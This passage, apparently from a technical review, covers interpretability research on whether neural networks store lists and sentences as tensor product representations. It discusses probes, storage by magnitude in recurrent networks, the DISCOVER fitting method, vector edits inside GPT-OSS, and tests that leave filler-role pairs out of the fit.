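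A control experiment weakens this apparent evidence that the model builds its board from shared parts. Lee and colleagues made artificial board vectors by giving each of the 192 combinations its own random vector and adding up the 64 that applied. These vectors have no shared parts, yet a TPR probe trained on them also reached 99%. Since 192 random vectors in the model's 512 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, a linear map can send them to any targets, including ones that share parts, which means the probe itself can introduce the sharing.

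The geometry of the square vectors the probe learned provides better evidence. With the real model, about 60% of a square's nearest neighbours were squares adjacent to it on the board, considerably more than in the control. Row and column distances accounted for 54% of the variation in similarity between square vectors, against 24% in the control. Lee and colleagues conclude that the directions have a structured factorisation, but do not claim that the model itself represents the board as a TPR.

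### Deriving a probe and a patch

If a network's vectors are approximately TPRs, one can work out what a linear probe for a given role should be, instead of training one. Zhang and McCoy do this in three steps:

1. Subtract b from the network's vector and apply an approximate inverse of W, which gives an estimate of the matrix.
2. Multiply the matrix by the unbinding vector for the role, which gives an estimate of the filler's vector.
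3. Take the inner product of this estimate with every known filler vector, and choose the filler with the highest score.

Each step before the final choice is linear apart from a constant, so together they amount to one weight matrix and one constant vector, as in an ordinary probe. The first step inverts W, which usually shrinks some directions almost to nothing. An exact inverse would magnify any noise in those directions, so Zhang and McCoy used a damped inverse.

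They compared these constructed probes with trained ones on sentences such as "the carpenter will see the magician", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. The vectors came from three text-embedding models. The table gives the accuracy on sentences that neither the probes nor the TPRs were trained on, with the trained probe first.

| Model | Subject | Verb | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.3% / 89.6% | 100% / 98.0% | 96.5% / 91.5% |
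| EmbeddingGemma | 99.8% / 100% | 100% / 99.8% | 99.9% / 99.8% |
| Qwen3 | 99.9% / 99.7% | 100% / 100% | 99.9% / 98.3% |

Guessing would get about 1% of the nouns right, so even ModernBERT's 89.6% is high. For each model, one fitted formula yields all three probes, and Zhang and McCoy derive sparse autoencoder features from it in a similar way.

They also used the formula to imitate activation patching, a standard way of testing whether a vector affects a model's output. The researcher runs a language model on two prompts, copies the vector at one layer and token from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Here the prompts described an event and then asked for its subject. One began "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other had "actor" in place of "linguist". If the vectors are TPRs, the two runs should differ at each point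 by

W((f_linguist − f_actor) ⊗ r_subject).

Zhang and McCoy fitted a TPR at every layer and used this difference to calculate one prompt's vectors from the other's, without a second run. They then compared the effects of real and calculated patches across all layers and token positions. The correlation was 0.9998 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.99999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.9999 for GPT-OSS-20B, three language models with publicly available weights. The average difference in the score, which measures how far a patch moves the model towards the other prompt's answer, was at most 0.0014. The correlations are stronger evidence than this small average, because patching typically has a large effect at only a few positions in each layer, and two near-zero effects always differ little.

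Zhang and McCoy suggest that the success of the constructed probes is evidence that different roles share filler vectors. However, the filler vectors for the sentence models had 128 dimensions for a vocabulary of only 82 words, so those TPRs could give every filler-role pair an unrelated component. The TPRs used for patching could do the same, and the patching calculation only requires that swapping one subject for another shift the vector by a constant amount. Both experiments therefore support additive structure, but neither establishes that the components for "linguist" as a subject and "linguist" as an object have a common source. The patching experiment also shows that the model's output responds to the calculated shift as it does to the real one.

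### Storage by magnitude

Linear unbinding fails completely if the role vectors are parallel, for example if the roles are just the numbers 1, 0.4 and 0.16. A network can nonetheless use such roles to store a list. Let A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), and multiply the first symbol by 1, the second by 0.4 and the third by 0.16. The list A B A becomes

(1, 0) + 0.4 (0, 1) + 0.16 (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4).

The larger entry belongs to A, so the network outputs A and subtracts (1, 0), which leaves (0.16, 0.4). B now has the larger entry, so the network outputs B and subtracts (0, 0.4), which leaves (0.16, 0), the final A. This works for lists of any length, given enough numerical precision, because each symbol has a larger weight than all the later ones combined.

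A linear probe can't read the second symbol from such a vector. In order of their first entry, the eight possible lists are:

| List | BBB | BBA | BAB | BAA | ABB | ABA | AAB | AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First entry** | 0 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.56 |

The two entries always add up to 1.56, so all eight vectors lie on a line, which a linear probe can only split at one point. A split between 0.56 and 1.00 gives the first symbol. But the second symbol runs B, B, A, A, B, B, A, A along the line, so no single split separates the As from the Bs.

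Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found storage of this kind in trained networks, as they report in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are recurrent networks with gates that control how much of each unit's value a new input replaces, to repeat random lists of up to nine symbols drawn from a set of 30. Networks with 48 units got 95% of the lists right, those with 64 units got 97%, and larger ones got essentially all of them right.

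Csordás and colleagues tested how the networks stored the lists by editing the vector to change chosen symbols and counting how often the network then produced the intended list. One edit assumed that each position had its own set of directions, and another assumed that each pair of neighbouring symbols did. The last edit assumed that magnitude encoded each symbol's position. It scaled learned vectors for the old and new symbols according to the position, then subtracted the old symbol's vector and added the new one's.

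| Assumption behind the edit | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| separate directions for each neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| same symbol vector, scaled by position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the scaling edit works on networks of the two smallest sizes. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the main scaling terms instead of learning them, accuracy for networks with 64 units dropped from 87% to 21%. The gates' behaviour also fits this account. In a small network, all the gates closed gradually as the list went on, so later symbols left a fainter trace, while in a large network, the gates of individual units closed abruptly at particular positions.

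The difference arises partly because nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 filler-role pairs, and 64 dimensions can't hold that many independent directions. Another reason is that these networks received each symbol they produced as their next input, which allowed them to subtract it. When Csordás and colleagues removed this feedback, a linear probe recovered 89% of whole lists from networks with 64 units, up from 1% with the feedback.

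Csordás and colleagues present their result as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks encode every concept as a direction, but the result is compatible with additive structure. In the worked example, the vector for A B A is a sum with one part per position, and each part is a filler multiplied by a one-dimensional role. The edit that succeeded in the small GRUs has a similar form. It scales each unit separately, multiplying a symbol's vector entry by entry with a vector for the position, as Multiply-Add-Permute does. This form is a linearly transformed TPR. It can also describe the larger networks if the position's vector is close to zero outside certain units, which may be why the scaling edit works at every size.

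Zhang and McCoy make the same general point in reply. Linear probes performed poorly on some of their GRUs and on their LSTMs, a related type of gated network. In a GRU that reversed lists of six symbols, a trained probe identified the last symbol every time but the first symbol only 59% of the time. The probe constructed from a TPR did about as badly, at 57%. This pattern is expected if symbols needed later have smaller magnitudes, because a reversing network outputs the first symbol last. Yet when Zhang and McCoy gave the decoders vectors calculated from the fitted TPR, these networks produced at least 99.9% of the lists correctly.

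The reply does not settle how well a fitted TPR would describe the networks that Csordás and colleagues studied. Zhang and McCoy used networks with 256 units and shorter lists. They did not fit TPRs to the GRUs with 48 or 64 units, where the evidence for storage by magnitude is clearest. Csordás and colleagues did not check whether transformers also store items by magnitude. They point out that this method suits a network that reads a list back in order or in reverse, but not one that must look up an arbitrary item.

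## Fitting a role-filler equation to a trained network

Averaging recovers the parts of a vector if the inputs form a complete grid, but lists of varying length and sentences of varying structure do not form one. For such inputs, researchers choose a formula that combines parts into a whole, then adjust the parts by gradient descent until the formula reproduces the network's vectors as closely as possible. The remaining error measures how far the vectors depart from the formula.

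### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a general measure. The researcher supplies three things:

- a parse of each input, which is a tree such as ⟨⟨green, square⟩, ⟨blue, triangle⟩⟩
- a composition function ∗, which makes one vector out of two
- a distance δ between vectors.

Each primitive, such as "green", has an unknown vector. Composing these vectors up the tree for an input x gives a prediction ẑ_x of the network's vector z_x. Training adjusts the primitive vectors to minimise the sum of the distances δ(z_x, ẑ_x) over all inputs. The average remaining distance is the tree reconstruction error.

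When the composition function is addition and δ is squared distance, this is the least-squares fit described earlier for additive structure. In the two-by-two grid with the green square at (9, 5), the squared errors of the four cells sum to 1, so the tree reconstruction error, which is their mean, is 0.25.

Because a plain sum loses track of which shape has which colour, Andreas used θ ∗ θ′ = Aθ + Bθ′ for inputs with two objects, where A and B are matrices that training adjusts along with the primitives. Applying the function at each level of the tree gives

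A(A green + B square) + B(A blue + B triangle) = AA green + AB square + BA blue + BB triangle.

Each primitive's vector is multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the primitive's position in the tree. A linearly transformed TPR whose roles are tree positions has the same form, but it can use any matrix for each position.

The composition function has to come from a restricted family. Andreas proved that if every input has its own parse, an unrestricted function can always bring the error to zero by listing the right answer for every pair of parts.

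A low error also doesn't mean that the vectors carry any information. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks on a game in which a speaker describes two objects in a short string of characters and a listener has to reconstruct them. Pairs whose messages had a lower error lost less reward when they moved from familiar objects to ones left out of training (the correlation between error and lost reward was 0.50). But they also tended to earn less reward overall (the correlation between error and reward was 0.57), largely because some speakers sent the same message whatever they saw. Such a message carries no information about the objects, but the equation can fit it with no error.

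The measure is related to human judgements of compositionality. For vectors of two-word phrases, with addition as the composition function, the error tended to be higher for phrases that people rate as less compositional, though the correlation was only −0.34. "Polo shirt" had one of the lowest errors and "nest egg" one of the highest.

Later studies adapted the measure. Some sets of vectors are easier to decompose than others regardless of the labels, which makes raw errors hard to compare between networks. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the error by the error for randomly assigned attributes. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022), Liu and Neubig took the vectors for the parts of a phrase from the language model itself and fitted only the composition function.

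### The DISCOVER procedure

McCoy and colleagues also fit a formula to a network's vectors, but they judge the fit by whether the rest of the network still works. Their method is called DISCOVER, for "dissecting compositionality in vector representations". Their running example is the set of ten list-reversing networks described at the start. The encoders and decoders are GRUs, the lists have one to six letters, and each list's vector has 64 numbers. DISCOVER has four steps:

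1. Choose a role scheme, which is a rule that gives every letter in every list a role.
2. Give each letter a filler vector and each role a role vector, here with 20 numbers each. Binding and adding them produces a matrix of 400 numbers, which W and b turn into a vector of 64.
3. Run the trained encoder on 50,000 lists. Adjust the filler vectors, role vectors, W and b to minimise the mean squared difference between the formula's vectors and the encoder's.
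4. For each list in a test set, give the decoder the formula's vector in place of the encoder's. The substitution accuracy is the share of lists for which the decoder gets the whole output right.

The last step replaces the encoder's output with a vector computed from the formula. The decoder has never received such a vector before, and the fitting did not use the decoder. If the decoder still works with these vectors, the formula must have captured whatever the decoder relies on.

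R² does not directly measure how the formula's errors affect the network's output. For their own recurrent networks, Zhang and McCoy report an average R² of 0.94 and an average substitution accuracy of 99.97%, so the variation that the formula missed made almost no difference to the output. But a formula with a high R² could still miss a small component that the decoder needs.

McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes. The table shows the roles each scheme assigns in the list Q M Z C and how many roles it needs for lists of up to six letters.

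| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | first | second | third | fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | fourth from last | third from last | second from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | 0 before, 3 after | 1 before, 2 after | 2 before, 1 after | 3 before, 0 after | 21 |
| Wickelroles (neighbouring letters) | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

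With bidirectional roles, substitution accuracy was at least 99.98% for each of the ten networks. Accuracy was nearly as high with right-to-left roles but poor with left-to-right roles. The bag of words also failed, as expected, because it ignores order and the networks have to represent it.

The two directions differ because the lists vary in length. If every list had six letters, the first letter would always be the sixth from last, and the two schemes would be the same apart from the names of the roles. With left-to-right roles, the formula has only one term for "Q in first place", so changing Q to V must shift the vectors for Q S and Q M Z by the same amount. But the decoder has to produce Q second for Q S and third for Q M Z. It could compute the length of the list and count back, but right-to-left roles make this unnecessary because the last letter always comes out first, the second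 from last always comes out second, and so on.

The failure of left-to-right roles also shows that the formula does not automatically fit well. These roles are a reasonable way to store a list, and they give the formula exactly as many adjustable numbers as right-to-left roles do.

### Earlier results on recurrent networks

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced the method under another name in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*. They trained GRU encoders and decoders on lists of one to six digits. The tasks included copying, reversing, sorting and interleaving the digits, where interleaving means taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. The table gives the substitution accuracy, averaged over five networks per task.

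| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Wickelroles | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reverse | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleave | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sort | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The best-fitting roles depend on the task. Roles that count positions from the left fit best for copying, roles that count from the right fit best for reversing, and interleaving needs both. Sorting does not depend on the original order, so the bag of words did about as well as any other role scheme.

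The network's design, especially the decoder's, also affected which roles fit best. Some networks processed the digits along a given tree instead of in sequence. When both the encoder and the decoder worked this way, roles based on position in the tree reached 96% on copying, and no other scheme reached 10%. Tree roles still did best with a sequential encoder and a tree-based decoder, at 88%. With a tree-based encoder and a sequential decoder, bidirectional roles did best, at 87%.

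The method failed on networks in which both halves ran through the list in both directions at once, where no role scheme got above 18% on copying. These networks were also worse at the task itself, at 83%, so they may not have learned a systematic way of storing lists. They may also have used roles that nobody tried, or some structure other than a TPR.

McCoy and colleagues also tested which parts of the formula matter for a reversing network. Substitution accuracy reached 99% with the matrix W but never exceeded 0.1% without it, even when the sizes of the filler and role vectors multiplied to exactly 60, the size of the network's vector. Accuracy rose with the size of the role vectors up to six numbers, then levelled off. There are six right-to-left positions, so six is the smallest size at which all the role vectors can be linearly independent.

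The results for sentences were much less clear. The 2018 study examined four models that turn an English sentence into a vector: InferSent, Skip-thought, SPINN and a model of sentiment in film reviews. Because these models have no decoder that reproduces the sentence, McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the original vectors and counted how often a classifier gave the same answer for the fitted vector as for the original. On three of the four classification tasks, the bag of words did about as well as the other schemes. The exception was judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On that task, agreement rose from 58% with a bag of words to 76% with tree roles for SPINN, and from 71% to 77% for InferSent. Skip-thought stayed at about 37% under every scheme, little better than guessing among three answers.

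McCoy and colleagues suggest that these models mostly encode which words are present, plus incomplete information about structure, because their training did not require more. They point out that another model had done well at judging whether one sentence follows from another without using word order. The sorting networks make this explanation plausible, but it remains a conjecture.

### Four architectures

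McCoy and colleagues (2026) extended the list experiments to three tasks (copying, reversing and interleaving letters) and four architectures, with ten networks for each combination. The architectures were GRUs, multi-layer perceptrons, which have neither recurrence nor attention, and two kinds of transformer. An ordinary transformer produces a vector for every letter, and its decoder can look at all of them, so no single vector has to hold the list. McCoy and colleagues therefore built a "bottleneck" transformer, whose decoder can see only the vector at the first letter.

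With bidirectional roles, average substitution accuracy exceeded 99% in eleven of the twelve combinations. The exception was the bottleneck transformer on reversal, at 97.3%. Wickelroles did worse than bidirectional roles in every case, even though they provide 729 roles instead of 21. The number of adjustable parameters therefore can't explain the good fits.

The ordinary transformers contribute less to this evidence than the other three architectures. McCoy and colleagues assumed that each transformer vector holds one letter in one role, so the formula involved no addition.

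When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, a bag of words again fit reasonably well. But the best role scheme differed between architectures, and for ordinary transformers even the best reached only 87%. Either these networks store the letters less systematically, or they use a mixture of roles that none of the schemes captures.

### Full stops in language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues looked for a representation of the sentence at the full stop. These models process each token using only the text up to that point, so the full stop is the first token whose vector can contain information from the whole sentence. They examined five layers in each of seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. The texts were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences such as "The spy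 helped the poet", and complex sentences with subordinate clauses, passives and other constructions.

Since there was no decoder for these vectors either, McCoy and colleagues trained one, a separate transformer called the "unpacking model". It receives the vector of a full stop and has to reproduce the text before it word for word. It reproduced all the simple sentences at every layer, typically over 85% of the lists, and typically over half of the complex sentences. The full-stop vectors therefore carry a lot of information about the preceding words and their order.

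McCoy and colleagues then fitted TPRs to the full-stop vectors and gave the unpacking models the fitted vectors instead. For simple sentences, the roles subject, verb and object gave perfect accuracy. For lists, vectors fitted with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the language models' own vectors. Using the preceding word as the role worked considerably worse, despite providing 301 roles instead of 12.

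The complex sentences allow a comparison of linear position with syntax. In a simple sentence, the two kinds of role coincide because the subject is always the second word. For the complex sentences, McCoy and colleagues defined a word's syntactic role as the chain of grammatical relations connecting it to the main verb. Bidirectional roles, which are based only on word position, fitted clearly better than syntactic roles.

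This might have been an effect of the unpacking models, which had learned to produce words in their original order. McCoy and colleagues therefore trained new ones to produce the sentence's syntactic tree, in two formats. Bidirectional roles still did best. The full stop thus seems to store a sentence mainly as a sequence of words, from which the unpacking model can work out the syntax. Other tokens may store syntax more directly.

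The unpacking models were often more accurate with the fitted vectors than with the real ones they had trained on. For the complex sentences and the middle layer of GPT-OSS, accuracy rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the real vectors follow a TPR only approximately, and that the formula gives a cleaner version of the same structure. This is plausible, but the formula also has an advantage over the language model because it receives the words and their positions directly from the sentence. It can therefore restore a word that has almost vanished from the real vector. The 96% accuracy is evidence of what the unpacking model relies on, but it doesn't measure how much of each sentence the real vector at the full stop preserves.

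### GPT-OSS on six tasks

An unpacking model can read structure that the language model itself ignores. In their largest experiment, McCoy and colleagues therefore replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS and let the model produce its own answers. There were six tasks:

- arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones
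- changing the past tense to the present
- turning statements into questions.

They fitted one formula for each of the model's 25 layers. At every layer, they replaced the tokens' vectors with fitted ones, except for tokens in the opening instructions and examples, which were the same in every prompt for a task. The model then had to generate its answer from the fitted vectors. The experiment took a little over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

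The role schemes differ in whether a token's vector encodes only that token or all the earlier ones too, and in whether the roles are general or specific to the task. The most successful scheme uses task-specific roles and assumes that each vector encodes the whole input so far. Each role combines the position of the encoded word with the position of the token whose vector encodes it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector for "helped" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as encoded at the verb", and the vector for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, as encoded at the object noun". In arithmetic, the roles also specify whether a number is negative and which operators have appeared so far.

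This scheme did best on all six tasks. GPT-OSS itself answered 76% of the syllogisms correctly, 94% of the passive sentences, and over 96% of the items in each of the other tasks. With the fitted vectors, its average accuracy on every task was within 2.36 percentage points of these figures, and the gap was largest in arithmetic.

The contrast with the full stops is smaller than it first appears, because on the language tasks, bidirectional roles that cover all the earlier words came close to the task-specific ones. The experiments also test different things. The vector for a full stop at the end of a sentence need only record what came before it, whereas here the fitted vectors covered every varying token and the model had to carry out a task that depends on grammar. The task-specific scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, although McCoy and colleagues argue from comparisons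 between other schemes that this does not explain its success. Editing individual parts of the vectors, which the next section covers, tests more directly whether the model depends on sentence structure or on word order.

### What a good fit leaves open

DISCOVER only tests role schemes that researchers have thought of. For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues had to write rules for assigning roles in each type of task. A poor fit may mean that the network has no role-filler structure or that the researcher chose the wrong roles. Some versions of the method learn the roles, but they have their own difficulties.

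A good fit does not identify the exact roles either, because a scheme with more distinctions can reproduce one with fewer. If the roles "1 before, 2 after", "1 before, 3 after" and so on all get the same vector, they amount to the single role "second from the left". Bidirectional roles can therefore fit any network that left-to-right or right-to-left roles fit. Their success on the reversing networks does not show that these networks count from both ends, and since right-to-left roles did nearly as well, the count from the left probably matters little. Finding the simplest adequate scheme would require removing distinctions until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues did not attempt. Similarly, the same roles were used for every layer of GPT-OSS, but each layer may encode only some of the information those roles allow.

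Some of the fits also do not show whether the parts for different roles share a filler vector. For the lists of nouns, there were 300 nouns and 12 roles, and each filler vector had 300 numbers and each role vector had 100. Vectors of that size can give every noun in every position an unrelated part. McCoy and colleagues addressed this problem in separate tests with withheld filler-role pairs.

All the inputs came from templates or simple grammars with small vocabularies, and a short symbolic program could perform most of the tasks perfectly. Ordinary text is far less regular, and nobody knows in advance which fillers and roles it would require.

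The formula describes the finished vectors, not how the network computes them. GRUs and transformers do not normally contain an operation that multiplies a filler vector by a role vector. McCoy and colleagues do not explain how these networks produce vectors with the structure the formula describes, or how the later layers process them.

### Reconstructing a vector and reading from it

DISCOVER starts from the input and has to predict every number in the network's vector. A probe, such as the TPR probe that Lee and colleagues used on the Othello model, starts from the vector and predicts one item. It can succeed even if the information it reads makes up a tiny part of the vector.

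The two methods support different conclusions because a probe receives only the vector, while DISCOVER receives the input itself. If a probe gives correct answers on new inputs, the vector must contain the information. DISCOVER's success shows that the formula includes everything the decoder needs, but the formula may also contain information that the vector doesn't.

In large language models, even the reconstruction is incomplete. Zhang and McCoy fitted TPRs to the full-stop vectors of three such models and obtained an R² above 0.60 for each, compared with over 0.90 for three models designed to produce sentence vectors. The TPRs therefore left up to 40% of the variation unexplained, although the sentences differed only in their subject, verb and object. Unless the fitting fell short, the remainder must come from these words affecting one another's contribution to the vector, which a sum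 of separate filler-role pairs cannot express.

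## Whether the network uses the recovered structure

A high substitution accuracy shows that fitted vectors can replace the real ones, but it doesn't show that the rest of the network responds to their parts. If the fitted vector for Q M Z is close enough to the real one, a decoder will give the same output for both, even if it has learned a separate response to each list. Probes have a similar weakness. Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* that networks sometimes fail at a task even though a probe can read the necessary information from their vectors.

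A good fit also does not show that a filler's parts in different roles are related. Researchers edit individual parts to find out whether a network responds to them. They test whether the parts are related by leaving some filler-role pairs out of the fitting and trying to predict them.

### Editing one part of a vector

In a linearly transformed TPR, changing the third letter of Q M Z from Z to U changes only one term of the sum. A researcher can therefore take the network's own vector for Q M Z and calculate

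z_(Q M Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r_3rd) + W(f_U ⊗ r_3rd).

If the formula describes what the decoder uses, the decoder should now behave as if the list had been Q M U. The edit keeps the part of the original vector that the formula did not fit. It normally changes every number in the vector, so it does not depend on particular units storing the third letter.

Soulos and colleagues introduced this method and called it "constituent surgery". They applied it to a GRU trained on the random split of SCAN, which translated 98.5% of the test commands correctly. In one edit, they subtracted the part for "opposite" from the vector for "jump opposite left" and added the part for "around", which should make the decoder produce the actions for "jump around left". The decoder usually gave the expected output even after several edits in a row to one command, such as replacing "run" with "look", "jump" with "walk" and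 "twice" with "thrice". They did not replace "and" or "after", because these words affect the roles of many others in the command.

Unlike standard activation patches, these edits are computed from a formula fitted only to the vectors. Nobody adjusted the formula to make the edits work, so their success confirms a prediction.

McCoy and colleagues edited single letters in their multi-layer perceptrons, GRUs and bottleneck transformers. The edits almost always succeeded, whether the task was copying, reversing or interleaving. They left out the ordinary transformers because each vector in those models seemed to hold only one letter, so an edit would have replaced the whole vector.

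McCoy and colleagues also edited the full-stop vectors of language models to replace one noun in a list of five, or in a two-clause sentence such as "the spy helped the poet, and the author called the chef". The unpacking models produced the altered text almost as reliably as they reproduced the original text from unedited vectors. This shows that the unpacking models respond to the parts, but not that the language models do.

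### Edits inside GPT-OSS

The role scheme that worked best for GPT-OSS assumes that each token's vector also encodes all the earlier tokens, so changing one word means editing many vectors. To change "spy" to "astronaut" in "The spy helped the poet.", McCoy and colleagues edited the vectors for "spy", "helped", the second "the", "poet" and the full stop, at every layer. For instance, they edited the vector for "helped" by subtracting "spy" in the role "subject noun, as encoded at the verb" and adding "astronaut" in the same role. GPT-OSS then generated its answer from the edited vectors.

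They tried 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 examples of each. On average, GPT-OSS gave the answer appropriate to the altered input 90.3% of the time. The table shows some of the results.

| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| replace a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| swap two numbers in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| replace a letter in a Python list | 99% |
| change which function a program calls | 95% |
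| change which list the function receives | 96% |
| move a letter from one list to another | 95.0% |
| move an adjective within a sentence | 98.0% |
| move a prepositional phrase | 89.2% |
| move a relative clause | 95.8% |

Nearly all of these figures are above the average, so some of the other kinds must have succeeded less often. GPT-OSS also makes mistakes without editing, so some of the failures may be errors it would have made on the altered input anyway.

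Several of these edits keep the same words and change only their roles. For the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted "polite" as an adjective of the object and added it as an adjective of the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When the task was to change past tense to present, moving a relative clause also required a verb in the answer to change from singular to plural, and the model usually made that change. GPT-OSS uses position only when it compares tokens with each other. It does not add position vectors to its token vectors, so these edits cannot have worked by altering a built-in label for each position.

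McCoy and colleagues repeated the edits on the target tokens alone. This worked almost as well as before for replacing a word, but much less well for changing a word's role. They conclude that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mostly at that word's own token but spreads information about structure over many tokens. A formula can therefore include terms the model hardly uses. The fitted formula includes "spy" in the vector of every later token, but the model's answer depends very little on those copies when the word is replaced.

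The previous section left open whether GPT-OSS relies on sentence structure or only on word order. To find out, McCoy and colleagues used pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two positions in the word order but between different grammatical roles:

- "The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian".
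- "The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian".

Both edits move "popular" from fifth to eighth place. If only word order mattered, the vectors added for one sentence should also work for the other. With prepositional phrases, as in this example, the matching edit succeeded at least 94% of the time and the edit from the other sentence at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, the matching edit succeeded at least 98% of the time, but the success rate of the edit from the other sentence ranged from 0% to 61%. GPT-OSS therefore responds to grammatical structure, though word order may also matter in sentences with relative clauses.

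Edits can succeed even if the parts have nothing in common, because subtracting one part and adding another only requires the vectors to be additive. Lee and colleagues changed the contents of a square in the Othello model by replacing one product of a square vector and a state vector with another. The model's predicted moves then matched the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But adding the directions of ordinary linear probes, which treat each combination of square and state separately, also brought the errors close to zero. In both cases they tried a range of strengths for each edit, whereas McCoy and colleagues' formula fixes the strength.

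### Predicting pairs left out of the fitting

Suppose a researcher fits the formula to a list model's vectors using no list with C in third place. The fit can still learn a vector for C from lists with C elsewhere, and a vector for third place from lists with other letters there. If the network builds its parts systematically, W(f_C ⊗ r_3rd) should be close to the part the network uses for C in third place. If each pair has its own arbitrary part, the other pairs provide no information about the part for C in third place.

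The pairs are missing only from the analysis. The network's training data included plenty of lists with C in third place. The test therefore measures how the network arranges its vectors for familiar pairs, not how it would handle a pair left out of its training. Networks with systematic vectors can still fail on pairs they were not trained on.

McCoy and colleagues compare the results with a demanding baseline, which assumes that the fitted vector tells the decoder which letters are in the list, but not where to put those whose letter-position pairs were missing from the fitting. For example, if the list is A M C D Q W and the missing pairs are A in first place, C in third and D in fourth, the decoder could place M, Q and W correctly but would have to guess among the 3! = 6 arrangements of A, C and D. It would get the whole list right one time in six. With n missing pairs, the chance is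 1/n!, which is 50% for two pairs, 17% for three and 4% for four. With one missing pair it is 100%, because only one letter and one place remain, so lists with a single missing pair can't provide evidence of systematic binding by this standard.

McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two artificial models whose structure they knew. One had an encoder that was a TPR with random filler and role vectors. The other's encoder gave each filler-role pair its own random vector and added these up. Training might have made the second encoder systematic, so they froze both encoders and trained only the decoders, which learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy. When no pairs were missing, DISCOVER fitted both models well, which confirms that an ordinary fit cannot distinguish them. When pairs were missing, it still worked for the TPR but failed completely for the other model.

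The test also requires a way to discourage the formula from treating each pair separately. McCoy and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the mean squared error:

loss = error + λ(Σ_a ‖F_a‖ + Σ_b ‖R_b‖).

Here F_a is the list of the a-th entries of all the filler vectors, R_b is the list of the b-th entries of all the role vectors, ‖ ‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty tends to set the same entry to zero in every filler vector or every role vector, so fewer dimensions are used. They chose λ using one set of missing pairs and tested the formula on another.

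The penalty made a large difference in some cases. For the full-stop vectors of three language models, it raised accuracy with five missing pairs from 0% to between 86% and 90%. Many formulas fit the familiar pairs equally well, and the penalty favours a compact one. That formula's predictions for the missing pairs can be right only if they match the network's vectors, so the improvement does not mean that the penalty created the structure.

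For the small list models, average accuracy was well above the baseline with the larger numbers of missing pairs, though in some cases it varied considerably from run to run. The exception was ordinary transformers trained to interleave letters. This is odd because the formula had perfectly predicted the two pairs used to choose λ in those transformers. Perhaps these transformers handle some positions or letters differently.

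The full-stop vectors of all seven language models passed the test, apart from the first layer in some cases. GPT-OSS's vectors passed on five of the six tasks but failed on arithmetic. Even on the pairs used to choose λ, arithmetic accuracy with two missing pairs was 43%, below the 50% baseline. GPT-OSS may use unrelated parts for the same number in different positions. Alternatively, the fitting may have had too few examples to determine how the parts correspond, since there are only ten digits and three were left out at each position.

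For most of these tests, McCoy and colleagues used sentences and lists with a fixed pattern, because otherwise the network might have got information about a missing pair from another role. For example, if a network partly encodes word order, "doctor" in another grammatical role but the same place in the sentence would reveal something about "doctor" as a subject. A fixed pattern prevents this, but it also makes grammatical roles and word positions equivalent. These tests can therefore show that the binding is systematic, but not which roles the network binds words to.

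Zhang and McCoy obtained similar results with other networks. For lists of six numbers, they left out one number at each position. Substitution accuracy on lists with at least one missing pair averaged 94%, ranging from 82% for a GRU that copied lists to 100% for simpler recurrent networks. This is weak evidence by the 1/n! standard if most of the lists had only one missing pair. Their test on sentences is more informative because it measured how well the formula predicted the vectors themselves. They left out seven nouns as subjects and seven others as objects, and fitted TPRs to three text-embedding models. R² averaged 0.95 for sentences with a missing pair and 0.97 for the others. If the fitting had learned nothing about the missing parts, R² should have fallen much further. This is evidence that a noun's subject and object parts in these models have a common source, which the constructed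 probes could not show.

### What an approximate fit implies about symbols

In this debate, a symbol is a discrete unit that rules combine into larger structures. McCoy and colleagues describe three views of how symbols relate to neural networks.

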